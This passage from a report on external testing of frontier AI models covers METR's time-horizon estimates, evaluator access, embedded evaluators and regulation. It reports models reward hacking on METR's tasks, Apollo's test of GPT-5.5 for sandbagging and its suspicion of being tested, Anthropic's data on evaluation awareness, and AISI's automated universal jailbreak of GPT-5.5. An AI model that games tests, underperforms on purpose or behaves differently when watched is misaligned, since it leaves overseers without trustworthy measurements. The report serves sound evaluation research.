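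METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had good access to the model, but its conclusion on capability depended heavily on OpenAI's own results.

### Reward hacking in earlier models

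The effect of reward hacking on METR's estimates had been growing for some time.

| Model | Time horizon with reward hacks as successes | Time horizon after correction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 13 hours | About 6 hours | About 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 270 hours | 11.3 hours | Over 20 |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed that 14 were reward hacks. Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but counting them as successes would have lengthened the time horizon by 40%.

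More frequent cheating probably explains part of the trend. The test itself explains another part, because METR has few very long tasks. As models improve, the 50% point moves towards those tasks, and a decision about a handful of runs can shift the estimate.

In November 2025, METR projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would be no more than 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. GPT-5.4's corrected figure, published that April, was well below this limit, and its uncorrected figure was almost exactly at it. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its task set since the forecast.

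### Why better elicitation can't fix the test

A refusal-free version of the model prevents refusals, and a setup guide prevents some scaffold faults, but neither shows whether a model that copied the answer could have solved the problem without it. Access to the model's reasoning makes cheating easier to catch, but METR still doesn't learn how the model would have done on that run without cheating. More elicitation can make cheating more likely, because a model that works longer and tries more approaches has more chances to find a flaw in the test.

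Prompting is a partial exception, because METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could state the rules more clearly, fix the flaw the model exploited and run the task again. But this takes time, and the model may exploit another flaw.

Tasks that are too short cause a similar problem. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. As with AISI's hacking tasks, the strongest models fail too few tasks for a reliable estimate, and better elicitation only brings the score closer to the maximum.

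Longer tests are expensive because people have to attempt the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists complete every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

METR has begun to extend its tests. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and gives results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks like this one are harder to game with a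 trick that satisfies an automatic marker, but people have to judge the answers, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

### METR's tests of Claude models

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish the bound. But it saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task. Anthropic supplied a little more evidence, which suggested the model was roughly on trend. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to make a confident assessment.

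METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also had ten business days of access to the model with visible reasoning, and ran a few tests of its own to complement this evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. This agreement is weaker support for that view because Anthropic supplied much of METR's evidence. If Anthropic's tests under-elicited the model, METR's findings could reflect the same error.

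METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was also limited. METR had ten business days and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. It published these observations on 9 November but recorded them on 23 September, based on an early snapshot of the model.

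METR got much more information for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR based this disagreement on a private version of the company's report and extensive internal data. An outsider with ten days of query access would have found it much harder to challenge Anthropic on this point.

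### Apollo's test for deliberate underperformance

Even a long test with no flaws can understate a model's abilities if the model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it learn that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, then checking whether its answers got worse.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a third task involving strategic deception. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform, compared with none of the comparison samples.

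The comparison suggests that the story about removing knowledge or blocking release made the model suspicious. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it thought someone was checking for sandbagging. A model that behaves well in an obvious test might behave differently when the incentive to underperform is real but less obvious.

The other 48% of the samples, in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, are more reassuring. On the question-and-answer tests, the model answered all of those correctly too. If the same 52% applies to the third task, the model would have scored about 99.2% on the samples without signs of suspicion even if they contained all of its errors. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

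Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for unstated awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its alignment-audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. These numbers aren't comparable with Apollo's 52%, which comes from written reasoning in a different kind of test. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That is the important question for a capability evaluation, because a model that recognises a test may try harder, try less or carry on as before.

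### Outside tests of GPT-6 models

Apollo and AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, which had also tested gpt-oss, has published its own account of the dates and versions involved in testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days in total, but only a week with the updated versions.

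OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model with the same weights but different safeguards, including one that did not refuse requests. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. But an early version without OpenAI's external filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

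### Who can edit or block the reports

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve both reports. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

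The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were looser in that the companies had no right to approve it. They could still redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Any participant could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

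Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have varied. METR tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under unpaid agreements that let Anthropic review and edit its summaries, though METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic had stronger rights over a review of another part of its August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

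Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to publish what such access reveals. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outside readers can't compare.

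## Surveys of evaluation practice and rules on access

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio often get access to a model before its public release and can ask its developer questions. Most people who test AI models have no such arrangement. In a typical published test, academics try a released model on a task from medicine, law or teaching. Surveys of these papers, of evaluators' access and of companies' policies cover far more cases than individual reports do, but they measure elicitation only indirectly.

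### How far published tests lag behind the best models

The largest of these surveys, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), audits academic papers. It was first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. An AI model screened 112,303 candidate papers by title and abstract and kept 18,574 that report a quantitative test of a named language model. It then read in full the 4,766 of these, about a quarter, that the researchers could get in machine-readable form.

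To compare the tested models with the best ones available, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds this index from the results of about 165 models on many benchmarks. An ordinary average would be unfair, since models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, assuming that

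expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI then stretches the ability scale so that GPT-5 sits at 150. The number 150 means nothing by itself, and only the differences between models are informative.

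For each paper, the audit subtracts the index score of the strongest model the researchers tested from that of the strongest model available at the time. For example, if the best model in a paper is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142, and the leading model at the time scored 150, the gap is 8 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. The average step from one generation of a model to the next is about 12 points, so the median paper tested a model almost a generation behind. Only about one paper in six tested the strongest model available. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

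The direction of this result is secure, but its size depends on when the tests took place. Fewer than a fifth of the full texts give a test date. For the rest, the audit assumes testing happened 180 days before publication. If the real delay was longer, the best model available at testing was weaker and the gap was smaller. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if the assumed delay is a full year and rises to 14.84 if there is no delay. Among the 746 papers that give a usable date, the median is 3.52, close to the one-year figure. This suggests that 180 days may be too short, although researchers who record their dates may also tend to test better models.

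A lag of 10 points comes from the choice of model, so it isn't an elicitation gap in the usual sense. But readers may still make the same kind of mistake, concluding that AI can't do a task when a better model could. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

### What papers disclose about their setup

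The audit addresses elicitation more directly when it examines which settings the papers report. The table covers the papers read in full and counts a paper for a setting only if its model offered that setting.

| Setting | Share of papers that report it |
| --- | --- |
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

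Papers also rarely mention a scaffold. The share of papers that reported every setting that applied rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

These figures are worrying for anyone interpreting the papers, because turning reasoning off or leaving out tools can change a score a lot. But disclosure is a weak proxy for elicitation quality. A researcher who asked each question once, with reasoning off and no tools, could get full marks for disclosure just by saying so, despite having elicited very little. Another might spend a month tuning a scaffold and describe it in half a sentence. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they can't tell whether the unreported details would have changed any result.

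They also illustrate how several weak choices might combine. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that CAISI also uses, and apply nine downgrades to reach 9.9%. Even nine choices that each preserve 90% of the score would together leave only 39% of it (0.9^9). But the three downgrades with direct measurements each also involve switching to an older model, and the other six are estimates. The effects also interact, as those of extra budget and better tools do. The example shows that small losses can add up, but the drop from 80.8% to 9.9% is not a measured elicitation gap.

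The audit provides little evidence about specialist evaluators. It excludes papers that test only unreleased models, so it would miss most pre-release work, and few of its papers come from groups whose job is to find a model's upper limit. Still, readers of most academic tests can't judge whether the researchers matched the developer's elicitation.

### Three levels of access

For specialist evaluators, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is a more useful survey because it covers what developers let them see. It divides the access evaluators could be given into three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time. These categories are based on companies' and evaluators' public reports, existing standards, research on models with public weights, and advice from experts.

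The time evaluators get with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The information evaluators get can include training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
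| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read outputs, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

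Evaluators and developers can use these levels as a common vocabulary, but a real test may not fit any of them neatly. For example, METR had only black-box access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but it also had Anthropic's benchmark scores, which are far more than minimal information. For elicitation, black-box access with the developer's results may be more useful than grey-box access without them, because the evaluator can check its own setup against those results.

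Black-box access can also include a refusal-free version, but fine-tuning appears only at the top level.

Charnock and colleagues identify two main drawbacks of wider access. Evaluators might leak or misuse what they learn, and even next-word probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. Developers' staff also have to spend time setting up and supervising the access. They suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. These methods seem reasonable for sharing documents, but it is harder to see how a contact person would free up enough engineers to help an outsider fine-tune a very large model in the weeks before a launch.

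### Companies' promises and their responses

Access depends partly on company policy, and the research organisation SaferAI rated those policies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates 12 companies on 65 criteria, which the raters adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

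Elicitation is only a small part of these totals, so a policy with a low total could still score well on elicitation. The raters looked for written commitments and did not test whether companies kept them. A developer could have an excellent elicitation team and a vague policy, or the reverse.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. An outside evaluator may therefore elicit a model perfectly and still have no clear threshold to compare the score with. METR had this problem when it asked OpenAI for the criteria behind its "High" level and OpenAI kept its thresholds private.

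The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. The researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

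For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a response only if the company publicly described a particular change, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a developer may fix a problem quietly or announce a fix without crediting anyone. Under the Belfer Center's definition, a fix like the one OpenAI made after SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra would count only if OpenAI had documented it too.

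The study also can't count dangers that evaluators missed. Poor elicitation leads to fewer adverse findings, so a company whose models outsiders tested badly would have fewer to respond to.

### OpenAI's guidance and Codex as a floor

OpenAI has tried to narrow the elicitation gap. In its May 2026 playbook, it says it gives outside evaluators specific guidance on maximum elicitation. It also asks those testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which it calls a common floor. The aim is for evaluators to test a model through the kind of interface its users rely on, not only a stripped-down one.

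The playbook treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim they are meant to support, the model's version and settings, the tools and scaffold, the elicitation methods and the full budget, including attempts, time and cost. Very few of the academic papers in the audit would meet this standard.

Such guidance helps an evaluator a lot. Some large gaps between developers' and outside evaluators' results came from settings that the developer understood and the outsider didn't, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Working out the right settings alone can take weeks, which is too long for an evaluator who has ten business days.

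An evaluator who adopts the developer's setup also adopts its mistakes. If OpenAI has overlooked a useful technique, an outsider following its guide will probably miss it too. The two scores will then agree, and a reader may take this as independent confirmation. A developer also has little commercial reason to perfect its scaffold for the dangerous skill under test, so its guidance could work better for ordinary programming. A company that wanted a low score could leave something out of its guidance. There is no sign that OpenAI has done so, but an evaluator relying entirely on the company's instructions would have trouble noticing.

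Codex had no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds in METR's tests, so a score obtained with Codex should not be taken as the most a model can do. The safest approach is to run both setups, publish both scores and treat the higher one as a lower bound on the model's capability.

Outside evaluators can also use a developer's tools. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards across many requests). They then saved labour by using Codex, the developer's own software, to write a custom scaffold that applied the jailbreak automatically at every turn and after every refusal.

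### Evaluators inside the company

A more ambitious way to close the gap is to let outside evaluators work alongside the developer's staff. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed this idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access.

The main argument for embedding evaluators goes beyond elicitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late and cover too little. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the danger during that time depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that outsiders need white-box access for this reason. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because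 it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

The most relevant proposal for elicitation is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It calls for evaluators to have the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. An evaluator with that access could use the developer's best scaffold, see its unpublished results and ask the people who built the model why a test had failed. That would remove most of the ordinary causes of a gap between the evaluator's elicitation and the developer's, although the evaluator would still need enough skilled staff and computing power to use that access.

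OpenAI's first attempt is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire study how AI models behave and what happens inside them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

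NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners. The assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only as far as each assessment requires. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

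The pilot's first embedded assessments will probably add little direct evidence on whether outside capability scores match the developer's, because all four deal mainly with alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR will run elicitation experiments on models from a large training run, but to bring out misbehaviour rather than to measure the most the models can do. The recommendations in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly emphasise alignment and the monitoring and permissions of AI agents inside the company. These may be the right priorities, since outsiders can study some capabilities without being based at OpenAI.

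Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an objection in its title and asks how to make sure that access produces useful results. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the objection, since METR had good access but still didn't get a time horizon it trusted.

Apollo Research shares part of this concern in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that the commitments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings don't affect decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify. For a capability test, such a claim might be that no known setup gets the model above a stated score. The evaluator would then have a specific score to beat, and beating it once would refute the claim.

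Working inside a company also makes independence harder to protect. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks the standard can't deal with evaluators' fear of losing future access. That fear could affect elicitation even if nobody falsifies a result, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back may stop looking for a better scaffold once their score agrees with the developer's. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may address some of the concern about employment but not the one about access.

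### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that outside testing has to protect the privacy of both sides.

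Google DeepMind piloted double-blind evaluations in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. The aim is to keep the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

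Some evaluators now rely on a less dependable hosting company to keep their questions private. A secure environment could let them test the proper version without revealing the questions. It would not by itself supply a better scaffold or a larger budget, and it might make elicitation harder if the evaluator couldn't read the transcripts and fix faults between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, older model, and Charnock and colleagues note that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient at large computations, so a long hacking test on a leading model would be a much harder trial.

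### The EU code of practice

Everything described so far is voluntary. The European Union comes closest to requiring good elicitation. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

Besides state-of-the-art elicitation, the Code requires evaluation teams to have adequate access, information, computing power, staff and time. It gives 20 business days only as an example of enough time for most risks, so a shorter test doesn't necessarily break the Code. METR had ten business days each for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

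Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception depends partly on elicitation, because a signatory that under-elicits its new model could wrongly conclude that it is no more capable than the old one and skip the outside test that might have caught the error.

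Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The Code also mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They believe these correspond to their own three levels, but the European Commission could read the words differently. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

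### Rules and proposals in the United States

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The law sets no standard for elicitation, so a company that makes vague promises about it has less to violate than one that makes precise promises.

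Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded pilot as meeting commitments it made under a White House Accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside evaluators with access throughout a 60-day wait would have about 43 business days, roughly four times as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.
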